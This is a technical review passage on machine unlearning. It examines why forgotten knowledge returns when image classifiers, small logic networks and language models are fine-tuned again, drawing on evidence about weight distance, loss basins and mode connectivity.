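Weight Distortion adds random noise to the weights, yet relearning the retain set afterwards restores little of the forget set. This is surprising because Stone and Jupp found free-lunch learning in linear networks after random noise, meaning that relearning some associations also restored others.

A likely reason is that the retain data has already had most of its effect on the weights before relearning begins. In the linear experiments, relearning starts straight after the noise is added. Weight Distortion first trains on the retain set for up to 100 epochs, ten times as many as the relearning run. Any recovery caused by the retain data would happen during that training and count towards the unlearned model's starting accuracy. By then the retain loss should be nearly flat, so its gradient would move the weights very little during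 relearning.

SCRUB ends in a different state because its training alternates between steps on the forget set and steps on the retain set, so the final weights are a compromise between the two. Relearning stops the steps on the forget set, and the retain gradient can then act unopposed. This is an interpretation, and testing it would require measuring the retain gradient at the end of each method.

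It also can't be the whole explanation, because a single epoch of repair gave nearly the same resistance. The retain data were still pulling the weights strongly after that epoch, since relearning raised the network's test accuracy from 84.49% to 90.14%. Yet accuracy on the forget set stopped at 61%, so the retain data were not pulling the weights back to a model that remembered the forgotten images.

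The linear theory may explain this, because it predicts weaker recovery in networks with more spare weights. If each of the 49,500 retain images fixes ten outputs, together they impose 495,000 constraints on 11 million weights. Relearning would then remove about 4.5% of the squared displacement and shorten the distance by only about 2%. ResNet-18 is not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it indicates that most of the noise lies in directions that the retain data do not constrain.

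SCRUB moves the weights along gradients computed on images, not in random directions. Because forget and retain images share many features, much of this movement may lie in directions that retain data affect and can reverse. On this view, noise hinders relearning because of its direction, and the large distance is a side effect of adding enough noise to make the network forget.

A Weight Distortion model with one epoch of repair and ten of relearning scored 61.07% on the forget set, but a model with ten epochs of repair and no relearning scored 52.75%. Both had trained on the same retain data for about the same time after the noise was added, at the same nominal learning rate, so something else must have differed between repair and relearning. That difference, perhaps in how the learning rate changed over time, may account for some of the recovery counted as relearning in the table.

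Privacy research offers another explanation for the effect of noise. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) also fine-tunes on retained data with added noise, and derives a formal guarantee from never using the forgotten data in this process. The noise obscures whatever trace of those data remains in the weights, and further training without them can't restore it. Weight Distortion is similar but adds noise only once and has no such guarantee. Loss of accuracy is a concern with the certified method too, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes a remedy.

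Tran and Woo shrink the weights and add a little random noise to them at every unlearning step. This generally slowed relearning in image classifiers, even when the fine-tuning data were the forget set itself, but it did not slow relearning in Stable Diffusion, an image generator from which they tried to remove the ability to produce nude images. Adding noise to an existing unlearning method called ESD cut the score for nudity in the generated images from 0.413 to 0.224, but the model relearned slightly faster, with the measure of relearning delay falling from 538 to 524. A second unlearning method showed the same pattern, with the delay falling from 530 to 525. Tran and Woo suspect the cause is the Adam optimiser, which they used for the generator, whereas they used plain gradient descent for the classifiers. If Siddiqui and colleagues also used Adam for relearning, it is unlikely to be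 the whole reason, because noise slowed recovery in their classifiers.

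## Do the weights travel back? Small networks that can be inspected

The experiments on image classifiers measured how far unlearning moved the weights, but not where relearning moved them afterwards. They therefore did not test the argument's third premise, which is that fine-tuning pushes the weights back toward the original model. Kodama and colleagues tested this premise in networks small enough for a person to locate a piece of knowledge in the weights and follow it through unlearning and relearning.

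### Reading a clause off the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained such networks to evaluate logical formulas. A formula joins several clauses with "or", and each clause joins several variables with "and". The network receives each variable as 1 (true) or 0 (false) and has to output "true" if all the variables in at least one clause are true. It has one hidden layer and one output neuron.

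The first layer's weights form a grid with a row for each hidden neuron and a column for each variable. In one network, trained on a formula of eight pairs, x₃ and x₁₁ formed a clause. Among the neurons that push the output toward "true", the columns for these two variables were almost identical, with positive weights into neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. For this clause, each of the six neurons computes roughly

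r(x₃ + x₁₁ − b),

where r is the ReLU function and b is a threshold that the sum clearly exceeds only when both variables are true.

Each neuron serves several clauses. Neuron 4 responds to four of the eight pairs, so its activity alone does not identify a clause, but the pattern across neurons does. The variables x₃ and x₄ belong to different clauses and share only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produce a much weaker signal than x₃ and x₁₁. Neuron 3, which pushes the output toward "false", offsets that weak signal because it responds to x₃ and x₄ together. It responds much less to x₃ and x₁₁, whose weights into it have opposite signs.

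Adler and colleagues could reconstruct whole formulas of this kind from the first layer alone. They paired each variable with the one whose absolute weights correlated best with its own. These pairings were almost always correct if the network had trained on enough examples.

### How quickly an erased clause returns

Kodama and colleagues used formulas of four to eight clauses, each with four to eight variables, and treated each clause as a piece of knowledge. They erased one or two target clauses with gradient ascent, distillation or the task-vector method. For distillation, they trained a student network from random weights, using only data without the target clause. For the task-vector method, they fine-tuned a copy of the network to strengthen the target clause, then moved the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction.

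They chose settings under which a test network recognised no examples of the target clause and as many as possible of the others. They then fine-tuned each unlearned network on examples of the target clause, of the other clauses, or of all clauses. A clause counted as recovered when the network recognised 80% of the examples that satisfied it, a true-positive rate of 80%. Runs that had not reached this level after 60 epochs counted as failures. (Kodama and colleagues define recovery time in steps but report it in epochs. The weights moved too far for 60 single updates at the stated learning rate of 0.0002, so the counts are probably passes through the data.)

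| Method | Fine-tuning data | Median epochs, separate variables | Not recovered | Median epochs, shared variables | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Target clause | 7 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses | 37 | 54% | 25 | 17% |
| Gradient ascent | All clauses | 9 | 0% | 8 | 0% |
| Task vector | Target clause | 10 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| Task vector | Other clauses | 14 | 17% | 6 | 0% |
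| Task vector | All clauses | 10 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Distillation | Target clause | 17 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Distillation | Other clauses | – | 100% | 59 | 94% |
| Distillation | All clauses | – | 100% | – | 100% |

Kodama and colleagues measured the cosine distance between a clause's weights before and after unlearning, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. With separate variables, the distance was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent, at most 0.017 after the task-vector method, and about 1 after distillation. The distilled students hardly ever recovered the clause from other clauses, while the networks produced by the other two methods often did.

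However, distance ranks the two nearby kinds in the wrong order. Gradient ascent left smaller cosine distances than the task-vector method, but recovery from other clauses took longer and failed three times as often. The medians understate the difference in recovery time, because more than half of the gradient-ascent runs never recovered and the 37-epoch figure can only describe the rest.

Cosine distance also ignores the length of the weight vector. If unlearning halved all of a clause's weights, the network might no longer recognise the clause, but the cosine distance would be zero. A value near zero therefore means that the weights kept nearly the same proportions, though they may still have moved far.

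Overlap between clauses had a clearer effect. When clauses shared variables, the failure rate for gradient ascent fell from 54% to 17%, and the task-vector networks recovered in 6 epochs instead of 14. The cosine distances were about as small as before. The effect of overlap fits the idea that training on other material restores forgotten knowledge through shared features.

Fine-tuning on the target clause alone is a poor test of what survived. The distilled students had never trained on the clause, yet they learned it in 17 epochs, only ten more than the gradient-ascent networks needed. The difference was much larger when the networks were fine-tuned on a mixture of all clauses. The gradient-ascent networks recovered the target clause in nine epochs, while the students had still not learned it after 60. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the students' new arrangement of weights does not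 easily accommodate another clause.

The 80% criterion counts only correct "true" answers, so a network that drifted toward answering "true" to everything would also meet it. The recovery times were published without false-positive rates. The same fine-tuning data rarely brought the students to the threshold, which is evidence against such a drift, but the students had already trained on those clauses and may have had little left to learn from them.

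### The direction of the movement

To find out whether recovery from other clauses came from random drift or from a directed reversal of the erasure, Kodama and colleagues looked at the weights from one clause's variables into one neuron. Let d₀ be the change that would take these weights from their unlearned values back to their original ones, and d_f the change that fine-tuning actually made. The part of d_f that is parallel to d₀ is

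d_∥ = (d_f · d₀ / ‖d₀‖²) d₀,

and the parallel share is ‖d_∥‖ / ‖d_f‖. It is 1 if fine-tuning moves the weights exactly along the line of the erasure and 0 if it moves them at right angles to that line.

After the task-vector method and fine-tuning on other clauses, the average share for the target clause was 0.99 in neurons that push the output toward "false" and 1.00 in those that push it toward "true". After gradient ascent, the figures were 0.98 and 0.99. The vectors have only four to eight entries, so even a random direction would have an average share of about 0.42 with four entries and 0.29 with eight. The measured shares are far higher, which rules out random drift as the main explanation. They also don't fit Harvey and Stone's hypersphere argument, in which the movement is almost perpendicular to the way back.

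A high share is weaker evidence that the weights return, because the formula uses lengths, which have no sign. Suppose a clause's four weights into a neuron were all 1 in the original network and 0.8 after unlearning. Fine-tuning them to either 0.9 or 0.7 would give a share of 1, although 0.9 is halfway back to the original value and 0.7 is further away. In runs where the clause came back, the weights presumably moved toward their original values, but the averages appear to include the many gradient-ascent runs where it didn't.

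The share also does not measure how much of the erasure fine-tuning reversed, since covering 1% of the way back gives the same share as covering all of it. During fine-tuning on other-clause data, the target clause's weights moved by an average of 0.18 to 0.19 after the task-vector method and 0.10 to 0.11 after gradient ascent, so they moved further after the method with more frequent recovery. Kodama and colleagues do not report how far the erasure itself moved the weights, so the fraction reversed is unknown.

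Symmetry in the task may also produce high shares. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, and in many neurons they have nearly equal weights. Training that changes one of these weights should change the others in much the same way, so unlearning and fine-tuning would both tend to move them along a single line, in either direction. This could explain why clauses that had not been erased had shares of 0.96 to 0.99 under the same fine-tuning. When clauses shared variables, which makes the variables' roles unequal, the shares for the clauses that had not been erased fell to 0.77 and 0.83 after gradient ascent. But the target clause's share stayed at 0.98, so symmetry is probably not the whole explanation.

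Unlike the parallel share, cosine similarity shows whether the weights moved along a direction or against it. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it on a language model unlearned with NPO and reports that later fine-tuning shifted the weights toward the opposite of the unlearning direction.

### Recovery without a full return

Other controlled experiments show that a network can regain lost performance while most of its weights stay where they are or move further from their original values. These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, which causes forgetting as a side effect, rather than an unlearning method.

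In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked partly with transformers whose weights they had compiled from a program, so they knew exactly what the models could do. One model counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. Across their experiments, fine-tuning usually left the old capability in place and added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons often made a model use its old capability again. Removing a weight sets it to zero, which does not restore its earlier value, so this kind of recovery does not require a return to the original weights.

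In a two-layer network built by Palit and colleagues, recall of old facts partly recovered after falling. They followed a group of 128 old facts, and training on new facts cut recall of that group to 17%. At that point, the network still ranked the correct answer first among the group's own answers for 93% of the old facts, but it often ranked answers from the other group higher. Further training on the new facts alone raised recall of the old facts to about 55%.

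As in their transformer, a shift shared by all the facts hid the old ones and later reversed, while changes specific to each fact kept accumulating. Removing the shared shift from the first layer brought recall of the old facts to 100% at the point where it had been lowest, and to 91% after about 1,000 steps. Training reverses the shared shift only while errors on the new facts remain, because those errors supply the gradient. The old facts therefore become accessible again while part of the network keeps moving away from its starting point.

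Retraining on some of the old facts also mainly affected the shared part. When Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the training data, the lowest recall of the other 112 rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a similar division in a transformer trained on invented biographies. The model had learned to answer questions about 100,000 people, but its accuracy on them fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on 20,000 new people. Fine-tuning on half of the old questions restored nearly all the answers to the other half, which were about different people. Accuracy recovered to 96% even when this fine-tuning was done at the end of the new training.

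Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which each stage of training had changed the weights. The first 150 steps changed them along nearly the same directions as learning the old question-answering task had, while later steps used very different directions, especially in the lower layers. Angles between sets of directions don't show whether the weights moved forward or back either, but the old task's loss rose steeply during those first steps, so the researchers conclude that the steps mostly undid the earlier training. The model first lost its ability to use the facts in answers, while the facts themselves mostly survived.

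### Fast suppression and slow drift

The length of training affects whether knowledge survives. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked this for up to ten million fine-tuning steps. They again used ordinary fine-tuning, but on data with part of what the model knew removed.

The model was a transformer with 12.6 million weights, trained on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. The grammar replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with another pair, and continues until there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, any of six pairs could replace a given symbol at each level. To predict the next token well, the model had to learn which pairs stand for the same symbol. For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues removed three of each symbol's six pairs, so the new data used half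 of the original rules and no new ones.

The share of deleted pairs in the model's output soon fell from a half to nearly zero, first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the top. But internally the model still treated deleted and kept pairs as equivalent. When Luo and colleagues replaced a kept pair in the context with a deleted one for the same symbol, the final activations hardly changed, and the model could still use deleted pairs to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more steps.

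Luo and colleagues attribute the two stages to different kinds of movement. Because each Adam update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η, the weight moves by about ηt in t steps if the gradient keeps pushing it in the same direction. If random differences between batches make the updates change sign, it moves by only about η√t. To move a weight by D therefore takes about

D/η steps under a steady push, and (D/η)² steps under random noise.

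At a learning rate of 0.0001, for example, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Luo and colleagues tested the prediction at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The time until the model stopped generating deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until it lost the corresponding representations was inversely proportional to its square. Late in fine-tuning, the distance from the pretrained weights grew in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, as the noise explanation predicts.

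In a second test, they changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The remaining use of deleted rules then levelled off instead of continuing to fall. The representations still decayed as fast as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

A flat fine-tuning loss neither pulls the weights back toward their original values nor stops noise from moving them, so continued training on the kept rules carried the weights further away. Kodama and colleagues saw a return when they trained on other clauses, but their unlearning step had ended before that training began. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning data itself trained the model not to produce the deleted rules.

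Luo and colleagues also changed the drift deliberately. Weight decay moves all the weights toward zero, and so away from their pretrained values, over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is its strength. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, for instance, that is 100,000 steps. When this timescale was shorter than the random drift's, the representations disappeared sooner. A term that instead pulls the weights toward their pretrained values stopped the distance from growing and, when strong enough, preserved the representations throughout. Neither term changed how quickly the model stopped generating the deleted rules.

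This is better evidence that distance matters than a comparison between unlearning methods, because the data and the main training objective stayed the same. It may also explain why Siddiqui and colleagues found that recovery was less complete after longer unlearning with weight decay. More epochs would have given weight decay more time to erase what the retain data did not maintain.

### Relearning time after longer fine-tuning

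To measure recovery time, Luo and colleagues took models from many points in the fine-tuning and retrained each on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the model's choices at a given level, compared with 50% in the full grammar. The retraining data included the deleted rules, so the experiment does not test whether training on the kept rules alone would restore the deleted ones.

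Longer fine-tuning made relearning slower at every level of the grammar. Relearning time began to rise while the representations were still intact, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and relearning had to undo more suppression. A longer relearning time therefore does not by itself show that the model has lost more knowledge.

The baseline was the same network trained from random weights. When fine-tuning stopped after the fast suppression but before the loss of representations, the fine-tuned model relearned the three upper levels of the grammar faster than the new network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. After the longest fine-tuning, it was faster only at the top level and slower at the other three. At the lowest level it was slower from every starting point, because a new network learns those rules within very few steps and has no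 suppression to undo. These times come from a single run.

Distance and relearning time both rose during this fine-tuning, so they would correlate strongly across its checkpoints. But longer training increased both, and deeper suppression accounts for part of the increase in relearning time. The runs with weight decay or a pull toward the pretrained weights could separate these influences, but Luo and colleagues don't report relearning times for them.

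Luo and colleagues repeated the relearning test on a transformer of about 34 million weights that had learned English and French together. Well before 100 steps, fine-tuning on English alone had nearly stopped it from producing French. This time the comparison included a model trained only on English, which corresponds to the retrained model in unlearning research. After 100 steps of English-only training, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately when trained on both languages again. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed almost as long as the model that had never learned French. Its distance from the pretrained weights was a poor indicator of this difference, since they report only a slight change in the growth of that distance at around 100 steps.

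## Language models: what lies on the path between the original and the unlearned model

Researchers can average the weights of two language models in different proportions and test what each mixture knows. They rely on such tests because nobody can read a fact off the weights of a large language model the way Kodama and colleagues read clauses off their small networks. Cheng and Amiri tested 16 evenly spaced models on each path for five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU. They used TOFU, the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, and MUSE, a benchmark on forgetting news articles and books.

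Their paths connect three kinds of pair:

- An original model and an unlearned one. This path tests the premise that no barrier separates the two.
- Two unlearned models made from the same original. This path shows whether different unlearning runs end in the same region.
- An unlearned model and a retrained one. This path shows whether unlearning ends in the same region as a model that never learned the material.

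### From the original model to the unlearned one

Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a language model in the same loss basin as its pretrained checkpoint, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining the weights of several models. If unlearning behaves the same way, there should be no loss barrier on the path between the original and the unlearned model.

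Cheng and Amiri found that on MUSE, the mixtures behaved much like the original model over most of the path, and strong forgetting appeared only past a threshold. Verbatim recall, the ability to continue a passage word for word, fell before the ability to answer questions about the content. Similarly, word overlap with the forgotten answers fell before the model's outputs came to resemble a retrained model's.

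The scores may exaggerate this threshold. If a model always outputs the most probable word, its answer stays the same until another word becomes more probable than the right one, so the right word can lose much of its probability before the score changes. TOFU's measure of forgetting changes even more abruptly, because it is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with a retrained model's, and it stays near zero until the two are close. The forget loss could rise quite evenly along the same path.

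For methods that also train on retain data, the original and unlearned models probably share a basin of the retain loss, but the evidence is incomplete because Cheng and Amiri plotted benchmark scores, not losses, and followed a single line. Gradient ascent, by contrast, has no retain term, and its unlearned models perform badly on retain material, so they have left the basin. If the retain loss rises steadily from the original model to the unlearned one, there is still no barrier between them, and premise 2 holds even though they don't share a basin. Training on retain data should also move such a model back more easily than one on the flat floor of the basin, where the retain gradient is close to zero.

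A threshold near the unlearned end of the path would help explain fast relearning, but it would not make distance a better predictor. If all the forgetting happens in the last fifth of the path and fine-tuning retraces the line, recovery in the quadratic model takes about a twentieth of the steps needed to go 99% of the way back to the original model, whatever the distance between the two models. Retracing the line should also restore knowledge before verbatim recall, because verbatim recall disappeared first. An experiment could check this by tracking both scores during relearning.

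Retain performance can fall along an unlearning direction. The task-vector method moves the weights along a straight line, and *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) applied it to Phi-3-small, a language model with seven billion weights. At the end of that line, the model's score for reproducing the target text had fallen by 56%, but its score on a less closely related text had fallen by 21%.

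In image classifiers, *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) found no effective unlearned model along the straight line from the original to an unlearned model, and attributed this to loss barriers. The same result could occur without a barrier if forgetting happened only past a threshold close to the unlearned model, because every interpolated model before that threshold would still retain knowledge of the forget set.

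### Between two unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri also ran the same unlearning method with different random seeds and tested models along the paths between the resulting models. On MUSE, NPO and its variant SimNPO gave smooth paths on which every model had forgotten the target material and retained its other knowledge. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU sometimes gave smooth paths too, but the models they connected had unlearned poorly.

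The following table gives their barriers for language models of three sizes, with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. A barrier here is how far a forget-set score rises above the worse endpoint, averaged over several scores, presumably in percentage points. The mean barrier averages this rise over the whole path.

| Model size | Largest barrier, 1% forget set | 5% | 10% | Mean barrier, 1% forget set | 5% | 10% |
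|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 18.1 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3B | 9.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 8B | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Barriers shrink as the model or the forget set grows. This could mean that larger models have broader basins, but Cheng and Amiri note that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning. Two models whose weights have barely changed from the original will have no barrier between them, whatever the shape of the surrounding loss landscape.

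The training procedure also affected the barriers. Curriculum learning presents the examples in a chosen order, and second-order optimisation uses estimates of curvature as well as the gradient. The largest barrier averaged 3.0 between models that differed only in their random seed, 2.2 when both used curriculum learning and 1.2 when both used second-order optimisation. It rose to 8.8 when only one of the two used curriculum learning, and to 8.1 when only one used second-order optimisation. Cheng and Amiri conclude that these procedures probably lead to different basins. The lower figure of 3.0 for different seeds supports this conclusion, although 8.8 is less than half of the 18.1 in the table for the smallest model and forget set.

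Two unlearned models can have a barrier between them even if each is linearly connected to the original, because they may lie in different directions from it. These results therefore neither support nor contradict premise 2, but it could be tested by unlearning the same material with and without a curriculum, measuring the barrier between each unlearned model and the original, and comparing how fast the two models relearn.

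Smooth paths between models unlearned with different methods are also hard to interpret. Cheng and Amiri found that gradient ascent was smoothly connected to every other method on forget-set scores, and they take this as a sign of shared mechanisms. But gradient ascent can damage a model so badly that it reproduces nothing, and mixing such a model with any other unlearned model could keep the forget scores low even if the two use different mechanisms.

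### Privacy within one basin

Models on a smooth path can differ in ways that the main scores do not show. Along the path between two RMU models on MUSE's news articles, verbatim recall, knowledge of the forgotten articles and knowledge of the retained ones hardly changed. But a score for privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100, where zero is ideal. This score reflects how well an attacker can tell whether the model trained on particular texts.

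If models in one basin can differ this much in the traces they carry, they may also differ in how fast they relearn. Sharing a basin with the original would then not be enough to predict a model's relearning speed. The privacy score is only indirect evidence for this, because it depends on a model's outputs, not its response to fine-tuning.

Cheng and Amiri's second example is a model that classifies drug interactions described in text. Its accuracy on the forget set was stable along a path, but its accuracy on the retain set varied substantially. They describe this as variation within one basin, but it can be a single basin only for the forget-set score, because a basin of the retain loss would require stable performance on the retain set.

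### Averaging models along a path

Cheng and Amiri used these paths to build a model that resists relearning. They averaged the weights of two unlearned models and three evenly spaced models on the path between them. For NPO on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, this reduced accuracy from 24.1% to 21.5%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and both figures are below that, so the difference is not evidence of deeper forgetting.

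The relearning test is more informative. After fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text, the ordinary NPO model quickly regained its accuracy on the forgotten questions, while the averaged model was much more resistant to relearning. The paper attributes this resistance to a smoother loss around the averaged weights.

This result fits poorly with the idea that distance from the original model produces resistance to relearning. On a straight path, the average of the five models is the midpoint between the two unlearned ones. If the unlearned models' displacements from the original are u and v, the midpoint's displacement is (u + v)/2, so the midpoint can't be farther from the original than the farther endpoint. If u and v have equal length and are perpendicular, the midpoint is about 29% closer to the original than either endpoint.

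Cheng and Amiri also use curved paths. Their quadratic curve has an extra point θ₁₂, which they train so that the loss along the curve stays low:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

Averaging the five models then gives 0.375θ₁ + 0.25θ₁₂ + 0.375θ₂, which could be further from the original than either endpoint if θ₁₂ is far away. Without measured distances, the experiment shows that distance did not have to increase for resistance to improve, but it does not rule out an increase.

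### From an unlearned model to a retrained one

Most unlearned models were not smoothly connected to the retrained model on forget-set scores, even when the two were about equally useful on other material. Cheng and Amiri conclude from this that most unlearned models work differently from retrained ones.

Such a barrier can arise simply because the retrained model started from random weights. Linear connectivity typically requires shared early training or aligned units, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* notes, and such a model has neither. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) followed the straight line from an original to a retrained image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the loss rose sharply before gradually falling. But this explanation does not fit Cheng and Amiri's comparison with retraining on TOFU, because the usual retrained model there starts from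 the same checkpoint as the original.

General usefulness stayed fairly stable along the path between retrained and unlearned models, except after gradient ascent. On TOFU, the original, unlearned and retrained models may therefore all lie in one basin of the retain loss. Yet the retrained model does not recover the forgotten material when fine-tuned on retain data. In a test by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, its extraction strength went from 0.064 to 0.063. If all three models share a basin, sharing one with the original can't be what makes a model relearn. Evidence is still missing for the direct line from the original to the retrained model, which may not be smooth even if both models connect smoothly to the unlearned one.

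NPO was the only method whose models were smoothly connected to the retrained model. It also resisted relearning best among the four gradient-based methods in Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' TOFU experiments. After fine-tuning on retain data, extraction strength in the smaller LLaMA model rose by 0.089 for NPO and by 0.134 to 0.307 for gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU. In a LLaMA model with about three billion weights, it rose by 0.026 for NPO and by 0.068 to 0.211 for the others. A connection to the retrained model may be a better sign of lasting forgetting than a barrier to the original. However, the evidence comes from one method in two separate studies, and the NPO model that Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned on Wikipedia text still relearned quickly.

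### Measuring the size of a basin

A path covers a single line, so it does not show how wide a basin is. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured width by adding Gaussian noise to every weight and testing the noisy model on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. They define a model as having a basin of size σ for a benchmark if noise with standard deviation σ lowers its average score by no more than a small tolerance τ. Their loss is the share of benchmark tasks that the model fails.

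Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about seven billion weights, solved 88% of the programming problems without noise. It still solved 86% with noise of size 0.002 and 80% at 0.003, but only 45% at 0.005 and none at 0.006. Its mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change with noise up to 0.0015. When performance was measured by a loss based on the probabilities the model gives to words, it worsened gradually, with no flat region, which is a further reason to be careful with thresholds in benchmark scores.

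Adding noise of size 0.003 to each of seven billion weights moves a model by 0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251. Most of the fine-tuned models that Chen, Wei and colleagues measured had moved less than this. One epoch on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved Qwen2.5-7B by 3.14 at a learning rate of 0.00001. An official version for long texts had moved by 152. One exception, a mathematics model that DeepSeek had trained further, had moved by 359.

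By this measure, gradient-based unlearning barely moves a model. Gradient ascent moved the smaller LLaMA model by 0.875. Spread evenly over 1.2 billion weights, that is a change of about 0.000025 per weight, less than a hundredth of the noise that Qwen2.5-7B mostly withstood. Premise 1 holds comfortably in these units, although a smaller model may have a narrower basin. But the same displacement cut the model's general usefulness by two thirds, so we cannot infer from the size of the noise basin how far a model can safely move in the directions that unlearning takes it.

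### Random and worst-case directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues also used gradients to search for the direction that raised the loss most. In all three models they tested, every ability collapsed at the smallest step along that direction. Random directions miss this collapse because they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the damaging direction.

Fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers produced a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while general knowledge, mathematics and programming held up. At a learning rate of 0.000001, such fine-tuning moved the model by only 0.071. Unlearning needs a similarly selective direction that quickly leaves the region where the forget loss is low but stays in the basin of the retain loss.

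Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared random and chosen directions on the cybersecurity questions. Adding noise to part of Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, moved its weights a distance of about 404 but lowered accuracy only from 58.3% to 56.2%. RMU moved the weights 26.3, about a fifteenth as far, and lowered accuracy to 47.9%. Fine-tuning the noisy model on retain data did not raise its accuracy, which made it look resistant to relearning, but it had forgotten very little in the first place.

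Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion did make image classifiers forget, but its noise was five times as strong (0.02 per weight, compared with 0.004). It also targeted a set of memorised images, whereas the cybersecurity knowledge in Qwen2.5-14B was probably learned from many training texts.

### Whether a larger basin is harder to leave

Basins grow with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B has almost no flat floor, while the basin of Qwen2.5-32B is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model when measured in noise per weight. In Euclidean distance it is about four times as wide, because the same noise per weight produces a longer displacement in a network with more weights.

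A wider basin protects against accidental forgetting. Chen, Wei and colleagues trained one small GPT-2 model normally and another with noise in its weights, which widened its basin. They then fine-tuned both on web text and measured the loss on the original training text at equal distances from their starting weights. The normal model's loss rose from 3.05 to 4.90 at a distance of about 1.1. The noise-trained model's loss rose from 3.11 to only 4.55 at twice that distance, so it had to move more than twice as far to forget the same amount. It still learned a new set of instructions almost as fast as the normal model.

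They also prove a bound that covers fine-tuning in any direction, including the worst. If a model's average score under noise of size σ is p, then after it moves a distance d, its average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.83 at a distance of 0.001, 0.61 at 0.003 and only 0.02 at 0.01. Real fine-tuning goes much further than this, so the bound allows it to destroy the ability completely.

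The bound, applied to the forget set, gives a minimum distance for unlearning. Lowering the noise-averaged score from 0.9 to 0.3 requires a displacement of at least 1.81σ, or about 0.0054. A basin twice as wide doubles this minimum, so a larger basin is in principle harder to leave, but the minimum is still tiny. If an Adam step can move each weight by at most the learning rate, one step at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move a model of seven billion weights by up to 0.84. The same minimum applies to relearning if the unlearned model's scores are averaged under the same noise, so the bound also allows complete recovery in a single step.

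Cheng and Amiri's finding that larger models unlearn less well would fit a wider basin around the forgotten knowledge, but it could equally come from unlearning settings that were too weak for the larger models. The effect on relearning is also uncertain, because model size may widen the basins of both losses. A wider forget-loss basin means that unlearning must move the weights further, while a wider retain-loss basin lets them move further with less damage, which leaves a smaller gradient to pull them back.

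### Connectivity and recovery measured together

No published study appears to measure both linear connectivity to the original model and the number of steps to recovery across several unlearning methods for language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues measured distance and recovery but not connectivity, and Cheng and Amiri measured connectivity but tested relearning only for NPO. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) still listed the role of barriers and mode connectivity among the open questions.

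The closest substitute for a direct study of this path is *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which tracked the retain loss through 50 unlearning runs and followed each with the same fine-tuning attack. For each run, the researchers recorded the lowest accuracy on WMDP questions that unlearning reached while disrupting the retain loss by less than 0.1%, before continuing to unlearn. Fine-tuning never raised accuracy above that level, so the forgetting that had barely changed the retain loss survived, but it usually reversed the forgetting that came later.

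This result is close to the opposite of what the shared-basin argument predicts. The forgetting that lasted happened on the flat floor of the retain basin, with no obstacle on the way back. This fits the objection that a flat loss provides no pull. It does not settle the role of barriers, because the researchers measured the retain loss along the path unlearning took, not along the line back to the original, and compared accuracy after an attack of fixed length instead of counting the steps needed to relearn.

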